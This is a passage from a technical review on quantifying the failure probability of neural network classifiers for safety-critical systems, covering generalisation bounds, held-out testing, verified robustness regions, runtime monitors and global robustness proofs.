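| CIFAR-10 | nearest neighbours on a pretrained network (2026) | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | deployed network, retraining method (2026) | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | nearest neighbours on a pretrained network (2026) | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | nearest neighbours on a pretrained network (2026) | 20.9% | 23.1% |

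The bounds have improved considerably since 2017. The three results for pretrained networks have the smallest gaps relative to the error, but each comes from about 10,000 labelled images that the classifier had not used, so they are effectively test-set bounds. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

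A requirement of 10⁻⁴ is 140 times lower than the best value in the table. Part of the distance is due to the networks themselves, since no correct bound can be lower than the true error. The theorems would struggle even with a much better network, though. A tighter PAC-Bayes formula applies when the networks drawn from Q make no training errors, and it limits their average true error to about

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

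With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the logarithm alone contributes 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the bound would exceed the target of 10⁻⁴ even if training had not moved the weights. With a divergence of 1,000, which is small for a large network, reaching the target would take about 10 million training images with no errors.

### Two theorems cited as sources of priors

Zhao and colleagues cite two 2019 papers as examples of error bounds based on how developers build, train and verify a network. In the first, He, Liu and Tao prove a PAC-Bayes bound that gets worse as the ratio of batch size to learning rate rises. The batch size is the number of examples used for each change to the weights, and the learning rate controls how large each change is. Small batches and high learning rates make training noisier, so the final weights spread over a wider area, which can reduce the divergence from P.

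They also trained 1,600 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that accuracy did tend to fall as the ratio rose. This finding is useful to developers, but a correlation does not give an assessor a value for ε. It shows which of two networks is likely to be better, while a partial prior needs a number that the failure probability is unlikely to exceed.

The second paper, by Bagnall and Stewart, presents MLCert, a system for proving generalisation bounds in the proof assistant Coq, where a computer checks every step. It can relate a network's true error to its error on either training or test data. A simple bound of this kind uses the fact that a computer stores the weights in a fixed number of bits, b, so there are at most 2ᵇ possible networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every one of them exceeds its training error by at most

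√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

A network with 10,000 weights of 2 bits each has b = 20,000. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.34. At the more usual 32 bits per weight, the term is 1.36, so the bound is vacuous.

Checking proofs by computer addresses a real problem, because both Than and Phan's theorem and the one by Walker and Lomuscio described earlier are false. Trying to prove either theorem in Coq would have exposed the mistake. But a Coq proof cannot establish that the training data are correctly labelled or that they resemble the inputs the network receives in use.

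### Negative results

Many other theorems measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights. Bazinet and colleagues describe these norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, meaning that networks with worse bounds can have lower errors. For the negative correlation, they cite a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues that compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Some measures based on how well a network tolerates changes to its weights predicted which networks would generalise better. This finding supports comparisons between networks, as with batch size, but not an upper limit on any one network's error.

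Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that proofs based on uniform convergence may be unable to explain why deep networks work. Uniform convergence limits the gap between training error and true error, in both directions, for every network in some set at once. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and it was accurate on new points. But when they moved each training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified nearly all of the moved points.

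The moved points are as likely a training set as the original ones. A uniform bound that holds for typical training sets must therefore hold for this network on the moved points, where its measured error is close to 1 although its true error is close to 0. The bound must allow a gap of almost 1, even if it covers only networks that training would actually produce. The argument does not apply to bounds from held-out data, because the developers fix the network before they measure its error on that data.

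In 2023, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved a broader limit for networks flexible enough to fit almost any training set. If a bound depends only on the training data and the trained network, it cannot be close to the true error for every training method and every distribution of data. Even if the bound can also depend on the training method, it cannot be close to the true error on every distribution when that method learns some kinds of data well.

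The earlier example with 20 labelled railway signals shows the basic reason. The network switches from "red" to "green" at 0.4995, and there are no labelled signals between 0.475 and 0.525. The network makes no errors if the true boundary is also at 0.4995, but it is wrong on about 2% of inputs under uniform use if the true boundary is at 0.52. The training data and the network are identical in both cases, so any bound calculated from them alone must be the same. That bound must be at least about 2% to hold in the second case, which is higher than necessary in the first.

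To do better, an assessor needs more information, such as fresh labelled inputs or a justified assumption about where the boundary can lie. The theorem cannot supply such an assumption, which is itself a prior belief.

### From δ to θ

Even a tight and correct bound does not directly give the confidence θ in a partial prior. The theorem behind the bound guarantees that if developers repeatedly drew new training data and calculated a new bound each time, at most a fraction δ of those bounds would be false. But the θ in Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ is an assessor's degree of belief about one network and one calculated number.

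Before the data arrive, an assessor who accepts the theorem's conditions can be at least 1 − δ confident that the bound the developers will calculate will be true. This follows whatever the assessor believes about the network, because the theorem holds for every distribution of data. Once the bound has been calculated, however, its value can affect how likely it is to be true.

Suppose a company trains 1,000 networks, of which 100 have a failure probability of 0.001 and 900 have a failure probability of 0.05. The method gives all 100 good networks a bound of 0.01. By bad luck in the training data, it also gives this bound to 45 of the others, and it gives the remaining 855 correct bounds above 0.05. Only 4.5% of the bounds are false, as a theorem with δ = 0.05 allows. But the bound of 0.01 is false for 45 of the 145 networks that receive it, so an assessor who knows these proportions should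 have only 69% confidence in it, not 95%.

Using 1 − δ as θ is therefore reasonable only if nothing about the data, including the calculated bound, makes a false bound more likely than usual. A result much better than those of similar networks should arouse suspicion. An assessor who has beliefs about such networks can use Bayes' theorem to combine those beliefs with the result, as in the example.

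The developers must also choose the theorem, the cells or the distribution P, and the value of δ without looking at the data used in the calculation. If they calculate bounds for 20 networks and report only the lowest, up to 100% of such reports (20 × 0.05) could be false. Using δ = 0.0025 for each network restores the 95% guarantee, and usually loosens the bound only slightly because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

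Doubts about the theorem's conditions add to δ, and the largest is often whether the training data represent the intended use. Göring and colleagues write that their certificate extends to a change in the data, because they also obtained bounds for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs. But they calculated those bounds from labelled ImageNet-V2 images. The best classifier had a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet, but its counterpart on ImageNet-V2 had a measured error of 37.5%, so the ImageNet bound could not have been relied on for ImageNet-V2.

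### Using the data only once

If the same labelled inputs justify a partial prior and then count as operational tests, the assessor uses their evidence twice.

Suppose an assessor thinks a network's failure probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻². The network then labels 300 independent inputs correctly. The chance of this is 0.97 if the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and 0.049 if it is 10⁻², so the assessor's belief in the lower value rises from 50% to 95.2%. If the assessor now takes 95.2% as the prior and counts the same 300 inputs as tests, that belief rises to 99.7%, and the probability assigned to 10⁻² falls by a factor of 19 without any new evidence.

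Training images cannot count as operational tests, because the developers fitted the network to them. They can support a generalisation bound, and later tests can update the resulting prior if their inputs are new and independent. Developers should not retrain the network on those tests and keep the old result, because the bound and the tests would then apply to different networks.

The risk is greater with the tightest bounds, because most of them use held-out data somewhere. The 1.4% bound for CIFAR-10, for example, already uses the evidence from 10,000 labelled images, so those images cannot be counted again. The same problem can arise in PAC-Bayes calculations. Developers can reduce the divergence by centring P on a network trained on part of the data, but they must then calculate the bound from the rest. If they use images set aside for acceptance tests, those images can no longer serve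 as tests.

Unlabelled images are a less clear case. Kawaguchi and colleagues allow developers to use them to choose the cells, and Bazinet and colleagues use them to measure disagreement. Labels added later are new evidence, but the images have already influenced the bound, so counting the labelled images as ordinary independent tests would need justification. The simplest safeguard is to set aside the acceptance tests before anyone calculates a bound, and to keep their images and labels out of that calculation.

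## The view that direct testing should carry the claim

The tightest bounds in learning theory rely on labelled data that the developers kept out of training. An assessor who has such data can run the network on them and count its errors. This test requires no verifier, no distance d and no assumption that nearby inputs share a label, and it works for networks too large to verify. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, the result applies directly to the one network that goes into service.

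The test inputs must still be independent random draws from the intended use, their labels must be correct, and the developers must not have used them to train or choose the network.

### The limit from held-out tests

If the failure probability is p, the network passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

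(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻⁴, this gives n = 2.9957 / 0.000100005 ≈ 29,955.8. The network must therefore pass 29,956 tests (roughly 3/p) without a failure.

If the network fails k times, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (j from 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests fail. With one failure in 29,956 tests, the limit rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.58 × 10⁻⁴.

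The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) calculates how far a self-driving car must travel to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US, who average one death per 85 million miles or so.

| Failures seen | Tests needed for a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Miles needed to match human drivers |
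|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 255 million |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 403 million |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 535 million |

Developers should choose a row before they start testing. Suppose they plan 29,956 tests, see one failure, and extend the run to 47,400, hoping to see no more. A network whose failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁴ would then have a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%.

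Independence matters even more. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 29,956 images in 50 minutes, but they may all show the same weather and the same stretch of track. Suppose the images come from 1,000 journeys, and the network gets the images from any one journey either all right or all wrong. The developers then have only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit rises from 10⁻⁴ to 0.003. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative Bayesian results.

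### Coverage and testing on the same inputs

On a given set of labelled inputs, the direct argument from verified regions can never give a tighter bound than counting errors. Suppose a verifier has already verified a set of regions, and the assessor draws n fresh labelled inputs from operational use. Let U be the number of these inputs that fall outside every region, and E the number that the network gets wrong.

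If the proofs are sound, the centres are correctly classified and each region has a single true label, the network is right about every input inside a region. Every error is therefore outside the regions, so E ≤ U. The upper limit in the formula above rises with the number of failures counted, so for any sample the limit calculated from E is no higher than the one calculated from U. The two limits are equal only if the network is wrong about every uncovered input in the sample.

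The gap can be large. In the earlier example of signals on a line, the regions left 4% of use uncovered and the network's failure probability was 0.0005. Among 1,000 fresh signals, about 40 would fall outside the regions, and the network would most likely get all 1,000 right. Counting the signals outside the regions would then give an upper limit of about 0.052 on the failure probability, while counting errors would give about 0.003. Even if the assessor knew the uncovered share exactly, 74 failure-free tests would support the same bound of 0.04.

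The CIFAR-10 results of Ladner and colleagues show a similar gap for a real network. It mislabelled 1,646 of 10,000 photographs, but 3,396 lacked either a correct label or a proof of robustness. If the photographs were a random sample from use, the limits would be about 0.17 and 0.35. (Each photograph was the centre of its own region here, but an error still can't count as verified and correct.)

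If U is smaller than E, at least one of the conditions is false and the coverage bound is not justified. A single error inside a verified region proves that the proof, the centre's label or the assumption that the region has a single true label is wrong. Labelled tests can therefore also be used to check the regions.

### When labels are expensive

Defenders of verified regions can reply that estimating coverage, unlike counting errors, requires no labels, so an assessor can use unlabelled operational recordings.

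Coverage can also reduce the labelling needed for a direct test. Suppose the assessor draws 29,956 inputs from use and 96% of them lie in verified regions. If the regions are valid, the network is right about all of those, so only the other 1,200 or so need labels. If the network is right about these too, it has passed all 29,956 tests, and the upper bound on its failure probability is 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Coverage alone would have given a bound of about 0.04.

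The number of labels saved is proportional to coverage. With 20% of use covered, the assessor would still have to label about 24,000 inputs. The proofs are most useful when inputs are plentiful but only a specialist can label them, or when an operator moves a network to a new place and wants early warning that coverage has fallen.

It also depends on very high confidence in the regions. If the assessor labelled 300 of the covered inputs and found no errors, this would show only that the error rate inside the regions is at most about 1%. Testing to show a rate of at most 10⁻⁴ would take another 30,000 labels, which is the work the proofs were supposed to save. Confidence in the regions therefore has to come mainly from evidence about the labels and the verifier.

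### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Collecting thirty thousand labelled inputs is feasible for many applications, so direct testing is often practical for a requirement of 10⁻⁴. Some safety-critical systems have far stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft and a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains.

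Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate what such figures mean for testing. If a program fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs an hour, its chance of failing at least once in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ Ktp

A flight-control program might receive ten inputs a second. To have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, it can fail on at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. At that rate, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

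The formula also shows how weak a requirement of 10⁻⁴ can be. A network that labels ten images a second with that failure probability makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. The same probability is much more reassuring for a network that has to act once a month.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems of this second kind, if testers can run them much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same 10⁻⁹ requirement falls to 32 years for a system with one input an hour, and to 16 days for one with one input a month. They consider these figures optimistic, partly because someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct. Faster testing therefore doesn't remove the cost of labelling.

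They also reject two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they studied, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to do better, and measuring their joint failures directly would take as much testing as before.

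Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and has seen t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer who wants an even chance of surviving a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe from the start that the system is that reliable. This is the main reason for wanting a prior that tests can update.

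The argument shows that a strong prior is necessary, but not where one could come from. Littlewood and Strigini doubt the usual sources. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method, and then learns that it has succeeded ten times out of ten, should give it a probability of only 11/12 of succeeding again. Proofs can contain mistakes, and an assessor who knew that a proof was wrong would still know nothing about the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini expect combining such evidence to help, but not dramatically.

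The same limit applies to verified regions if the assessor estimates their coverage from a sample. To show that the uncovered share is at most 10⁻⁹, about three billion independent inputs would all have to fall inside the regions. These inputs would not need labels, so a large fleet could conceivably collect them, but a single uncovered input would raise the upper bound on the uncovered share. Only an exact model of the inputs avoids the sampling problem.

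According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but also notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

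In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) puts the practical limit of testing at around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. If aircraft systems failed dangerously at the higher rate, and every such failure were fatal, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40, so aircraft software is evidently much more reliable than testing alone can show.

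Bishop proposes a different argument, based on repairing faults in service. Suppose a program has N dangerous faults, a failure leads to an accident with probability a, and engineers successfully repair a fault after each failure with probability r. If the fleet stays grounded during repairs, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most

N × a / r

With N = 1, a = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 accidents, whatever the failure rate. Bishop acknowledges that early users could face a higher risk than later ones. The argument is also harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody knows how many distinct faults it has. With 1,000 faults, the limit would be ten accidents. Retraining to remove one fault could also introduce others.

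### Warnings from self-driving cars

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe mistakes in safety arguments for self-driving cars in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and related excerpts from the same conference paper. In several, developers fix each problem found in road tests and then claim credit for all the miles driven. Koopman and colleagues object that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a claim based on testing alone must restart the mileage count after every fix. Developers must also show that they have diagnosed the cause correctly, which is especially hard if the fix involves retraining a network.

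Fixing failures one by one may not help much if the remaining failures come from an enormous number of rare situations, because removing even many of them hardly changes the total. These situations also don't occur independently across a fleet. Blizzards affect every car in a region, and unusual-looking pedestrians appear all over a country at Halloween.

Simulation has a related weakness. Engineers can simulate rare events cheaply, but they first have to know which ones matter. If they keep fixing a system until it passes the same set of simulations, they show only that it is free of the faults those simulations can find.

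Koopman and colleagues point out that developers can gather much of the data on rare events with ordinary cars. Developers could also use these recordings to estimate the coverage of verified regions. But Koopman and colleagues warn elsewhere that human drivers avoid some situations that an automated car would enter. For example, people may slow down on tight bends, so their recordings would contain few images of a bend taken at full speed. Coverage estimated from these recordings could therefore be too high.

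They are also cautious about proofs. Formal methods might help with rare situations, they write, but the assumptions behind a proof could fail there. The direct argument assumes, for example, that every input in a region has the same true label. An unfamiliar signal could violate that assumption without changing the verifier's calculation, and testing would reveal the problem only if the signal appeared in the sample.

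### Testing a network together with a monitor

Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that groups recorded inputs into boxes, and they look for a guarantee about the network and the monitor together. The system accepts the network's answer if a new input falls in a box that represents good behaviour, and rejects it if the input falls in a box that represents bad behaviour. A monitor that rejected everything would make the system safe but useless, so the aim is to accept as many correct answers as possible.

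They want to state that the error probability is at most ε with confidence of at least 1 − δ. This requires combining a limit on the error rate inside each box with an estimate of how often future inputs fall in the boxes, and they did not derive how to do so.

The two parts also need more work. Bensalem and colleagues suggest calculating the first limit from the known inputs in each box. But if the monitor's designers drew a box around inputs that the network labelled correctly, the error rate on those inputs is zero by construction and is little help in estimating the error rate on new ones. In the second part, the text describes the probability that an input falls in a box, but the formula gives the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether it does.

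Working box by box could also require a very large number of labelled inputs. With 1,000 boxes and 95% confidence in all the limits together, each limit would need 99.995% confidence. To show an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ in every box, testers would need to run about 99,000 labelled inputs per box without an error, or 99 million in total.

Direct testing is a simpler way to get the guarantee the developers want. They fix both the network and the monitor, then run them together on fresh labelled inputs and count only the wrong answers that the monitor accepts. Suppose the network mislabels 300 of 30,000 signals, and the monitor rejects 1,500 answers, including all 300 errors. The upper limit on the probability of an accepted error is then just under 10⁻⁴, although the network alone is wrong about 1% of the time.

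The monitor rejects the network's answer for 5% of signals, and the system must handle these in some other way, such as braking or asking the driver. The limit does not cover failures of that backup. Bensalem and colleagues note that an overall error rate for the network is enough for analysing the whole system only if the network's failures are not correlated with those of other components. If low sun causes the monitor to reject an answer and also prevents the driver from seeing the signal, testers need to measure how often the complete system fails in those conditions.

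## Do verified regions contain the inputs met in use?

The direct argument gives a useful bound only if the verified regions contain nearly all the inputs the network receives in use. In the railway example, 20 regions covered 96% of a line. The same coverage is much harder to reach for camera images, which have hundreds or thousands of values instead of one.

### Volume and probability

An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.1. The region spans at most 0.2 in each dimension, so its share of the whole space is at most

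0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

Regions around all 60,000 training images would fill at most about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the space. If every possible image were equally likely, the uncovered share ε would be practically 1. Much larger regions would hardly reduce ε, because even if each pixel could change by 0.4 in either direction, one region would fill at most about 10⁻⁷⁶ of the space.

The number of regions needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of cells in the cell-based method.

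| Task | Input values | Regions of radius 0.1 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signal on a line | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 3,125 |
| Hospital tool for COVID-19 | 11 | about 49 million |
| MNIST digit | 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | about 10²¹⁴⁷ |

For a task with five inputs, developers could conceivably cover everything. For images they cannot.

However, nearly all the volume of an image space is speckle that no camera would produce. Only probability under the operational profile counts towards ε, and real images might lie close together. Suppose a fixed camera always photographs the same signal, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects each of 784 pixels independently. A region of radius 0.05 around the clean image would contain about 99.96% of the photographs, although it fills at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space.

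In the same example, coverage is very sensitive to the radius. At 0.03, the region would hold only 12% of the photographs, because a single pixel that changes too much puts the whole image outside. The volume calculation therefore can't establish whether verified regions contain real images, and someone has to measure how far apart those images are to find out.

### Distances between real images

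Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, compared the distances between MNIST images with the radii used in verification. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. For every digit, even the two most similar images were considerably further apart than that, so a region of this size around one image could not contain another MNIST image of the same digit.

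One reason is that distance depends on the pixel that changes most. If someone writes the same digit one pixel further to the right, some pixels turn from black to white and the distance is close to 1, though the two images look almost identical.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, repeated the comparison with a radius of 0.2, the largest used in a later competition. The regions contained none of the 10,000 MNIST test images. If those images were a random sample of the inputs met in use, the assessor could be 95% confident that the share of inputs outside the regions is at least 0.9997. The direct argument would then give a bound of almost 1 on the failure probability, although the MNIST networks described earlier were wrong only about 2% of the time.

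This count favors the direct argument because it assumes that a verifier could prove every region robust. But the 2022 paper reports counterexamples with three different wrong labels within a distance of 0.2 of one image of a 1.

Better verifiers could verify larger regions, but no verifier can remove the limit on their size. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so every region of radius 0.5 or more contains it. The network gives that image only one label, so regions that large could be valid for at most one digit.

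More training images would also bring the nearest one closer, but slowly. Suppose handwriting varied in ten independent ways and distances shrank in proportion to the gaps between examples. Reducing the typical distance from 0.2 to 0.05 would take 4¹⁰ times as many images, or about 63 billion instead of 60,000.

MNIST is only one dataset, and its digits, written by many people, vary far more than photographs from a fixed camera. But edges also shift constantly in images from a camera on a moving train or car, so those images are probably closer to the MNIST case.

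### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues proposed replacing these regions with ones based on the network's internal behaviour. A ReLU unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Images of the same digit often produce similar patterns of activity even when their pixels differ greatly. The 2022 method has four steps:

1. Run all the training images of one digit through the network and record which units are active.
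2. Keep each unit that is active in at least, say, 99% of those images, or inactive in at least 99%.
3. Define the region as all inputs for which every one of these units is in its usual state.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label.

Fixing these states leaves the verifier with fewer combinations to check. The MNIST networks had four or six layers of 256 units each.

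Lowering the threshold keeps more units and makes the regions smaller. Adding up the results for all ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

| Threshold | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At the 99% threshold, only 78% of images match their digit's pattern, because the threshold applies to each unit separately and an image must match the pattern on about 750 units at once.

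These figures count matching images, not proofs. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the entire input space for the digit 1, at the 99% threshold. It covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Their abstract describes this as 84% of the MNIST data, but 959 images are only 9.6% of the full test set. That is a real improvement on zero, though the uncovered share would still be about 0.90.

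The larger problem is that matching a pattern is weak evidence of an input's true label. Images in a small region around a labelled image plausibly share its true label, because they look much like it. A pattern region, however, contains whatever inputs the network processes similarly. If the network mistakes a certain kind of 7 for a 1, those images may well match the pattern for 1, and the proof then guarantees that the network will misclassify them.

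In the extreme case, an assessor could define one region per digit, containing every input that the network labels as that digit. The ten regions would cover all inputs, and it would be trivial to prove that the network gives a single label throughout each one, but the failure probability could be anything. High coverage by activation patterns therefore doesn't bound the failure probability without evidence about the correct labels of the inputs in each region.

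That evidence has to come from labelled data. All 959 matching images for the digit 1 were ones, which shows with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the inputs in the region have another label. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 such images, as many as a direct test of the whole network would need.

The 2024 paper enlarges the regions by removing units that the proof does not need. Starting from the full pattern, the method drops one unit at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the property still holds. The unit stays if the property fails or the verifier takes more than five minutes. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 units to 480 and raised its coverage of test images of that digit from 71.5% to 98.8%. The search took 751 calls to the verifier, but a version that drops random groups of units took only 33 and reached 93.0% coverage. On a breast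 cancer dataset, with a network of four layers of 32 units, the reduced patterns covered 95.4% of test cases with one label and 94.4% with the other.

The MNIST figures call for caution for two reasons. First, Geng and colleagues count a pattern as verified even if the proof holds only for matching inputs within some distance of a reference image, and they do not state whether their MNIST proofs are limited in this way. Proofs with this limit would not cover most of the matching test images. Second, their appendix prints the same results for the reduced patterns of 7, 8 and 9 as for those of 0, 1 and 4, so some of the figures must be wrong.

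This method cannot yet verify larger networks. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an older network for classifying photographs, but they say verifying them is currently impossible. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, they combined patterns with a radius of 0.12 and proved robustness for three of seven images, each against only one of the nine wrong labels.

### Global robustness

Another way to enlarge coverage is to prove robustness for all inputs instead of only around chosen examples. A network is globally robust if any two inputs within distance d of each other give similar outputs. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot give every such pair the same label, because its label has to change somewhere. The proof must therefore make an exception near the boundaries between labels.

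Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, make the exception for inputs on which the network has low confidence. Confidence is the largest of the network's scores after scaling them to add up to 1. They prove that the network gives two inputs the same label whenever the inputs are within d of each other and the network is confident about both. A stricter version requires confidence about only one.

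The tool TwoSafe represents all pairs of nearby inputs as a geometric set and tracks both inputs through the network. At each layer it also computes a range for the difference between the two, which is tighter than subtracting one range from the other. At the output, it checks for every pair of labels whether the network could confidently give one label to the first input and the other to the second. If the ranges are too wide to decide, the tool splits the set and tries again, with the parts overlapping slightly so that it misses no pair at the border.

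The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof that requires confidence about both inputs.

| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Distance | Confidence threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 seconds |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 58 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.9 hours |
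| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 11 seconds |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 seconds |

Earlier work on this property had handled networks of only up to 15 units. The proof for the activity network covers its entire normalised input space, but the collision-avoidance proof covers only part of the input ranges. With the threshold lowered to 0.6, the tool found a counterexample for the activity network at a distance of 0.01.

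Such a proof may also apply to no inputs, because the statement it proves is true even if the network never reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reached that confidence for every task except collision avoidance.

The stricter version of global robustness puts a verified region around every input on which the network is confident, including inputs nobody has seen before. Tobler and colleagues work with a related idea, a function that certifies each answer of a globally robust network as the network produces it. But such a region is centred on the new input, and nobody knows that input's true label. The direct argument also needs a correctly labelled example nearby, and in the MNIST measurements, no test image had one within 0.2.

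Global proofs do not reduce ε by themselves, but they could still help a guard that compares new inputs with labelled ones, because developers could add examples without rerunning the verifier.

Some work also uses "global" in a narrower sense. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that proves a limit on how much an output can change between two nearby inputs. Like TwoSafe, it tracks the difference between two runs of the network. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a unit and handles two cases separately, one where the unit's value is higher in the first run and one where it is higher in the second.

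The SABRE evaluation used 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 units. An existing tool proved 115 of them and SABRE proved another 204, so about 61% remained unproved. For images, both inputs had to lie in a box around one chosen image, with no pixel more than 12/256 (about 0.047) from its original value. Geng and colleagues found no second image of the same digit even within 0.05, so a box of this size around an MNIST image would contain no other example of that digit from the dataset.

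### Variation in what the image shows

Developers can also verify a network against changes in the scene instead of changes in individual pixels. They train a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, and connect its output to the input of the network under test. A verifier then treats the two as one network and checks it over a range of the generator's inputs.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a task of this kind, which Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak proposed. The generator draws a vehicle on the road ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that the second network's distance estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Splitting each number's range into fifths would give 3,125 regions that together cover everything the generator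 can draw, but the competition tasks cover only small ranges.

This approach also supplies a true answer for every image, provided the generator draws the vehicle at the requested distance. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar method for driving, which verifies a controller over convex regions in a generator's input space and extends the check to changes in brightness and motion blur.

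Fewer generator inputs make the proofs easier. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) studies networks that compress a message into a few numbers before sending it. With 16 numbers, its better method proved half of the properties tested. With 32 it proved 13 properties, and with 64 it proved one. But a generator with few inputs can reproduce less of the variety in real photographs, so the regions that are easier to verify may contain fewer of the inputs met in use.

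A proof over a generator's inputs covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real photograph will almost never match one of these exactly. To cover more real photographs, the verifier could allow each pixel of a generated image to vary by up to d. The covered share would then be the proportion of new photographs that the generator can reproduce to within d at every pixel.

This would make the proofs much harder, because the verifier would again have to consider every pixel. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that, in their cell-based method, compressing images can make the operational profile easier to estimate but doesn't reduce the number of cells to check, because robustness concerns the original pixels.

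### Probability of error within a region

The earlier methods that bound the probability of an error in a region are examples of quantitative verification. Suppose 1% of the inputs met in use fall in a region, and the network is wrong on one in a million of those. The direct argument would have to discard the region, adding 0.01 to ε, whereas a quantitative proof would add only 10⁻⁸.

Li and colleagues first sample inputs to see roughly where the output changes from safe to unsafe. They use the samples to build a regression tree, which divides the input space into boxes for the verifier to check. The method then refines the areas with the most probability first. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits the problem according to the states of the network's internal units. This could help when there are many input dimensions, since dividing each of 784 pixel ranges in two would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

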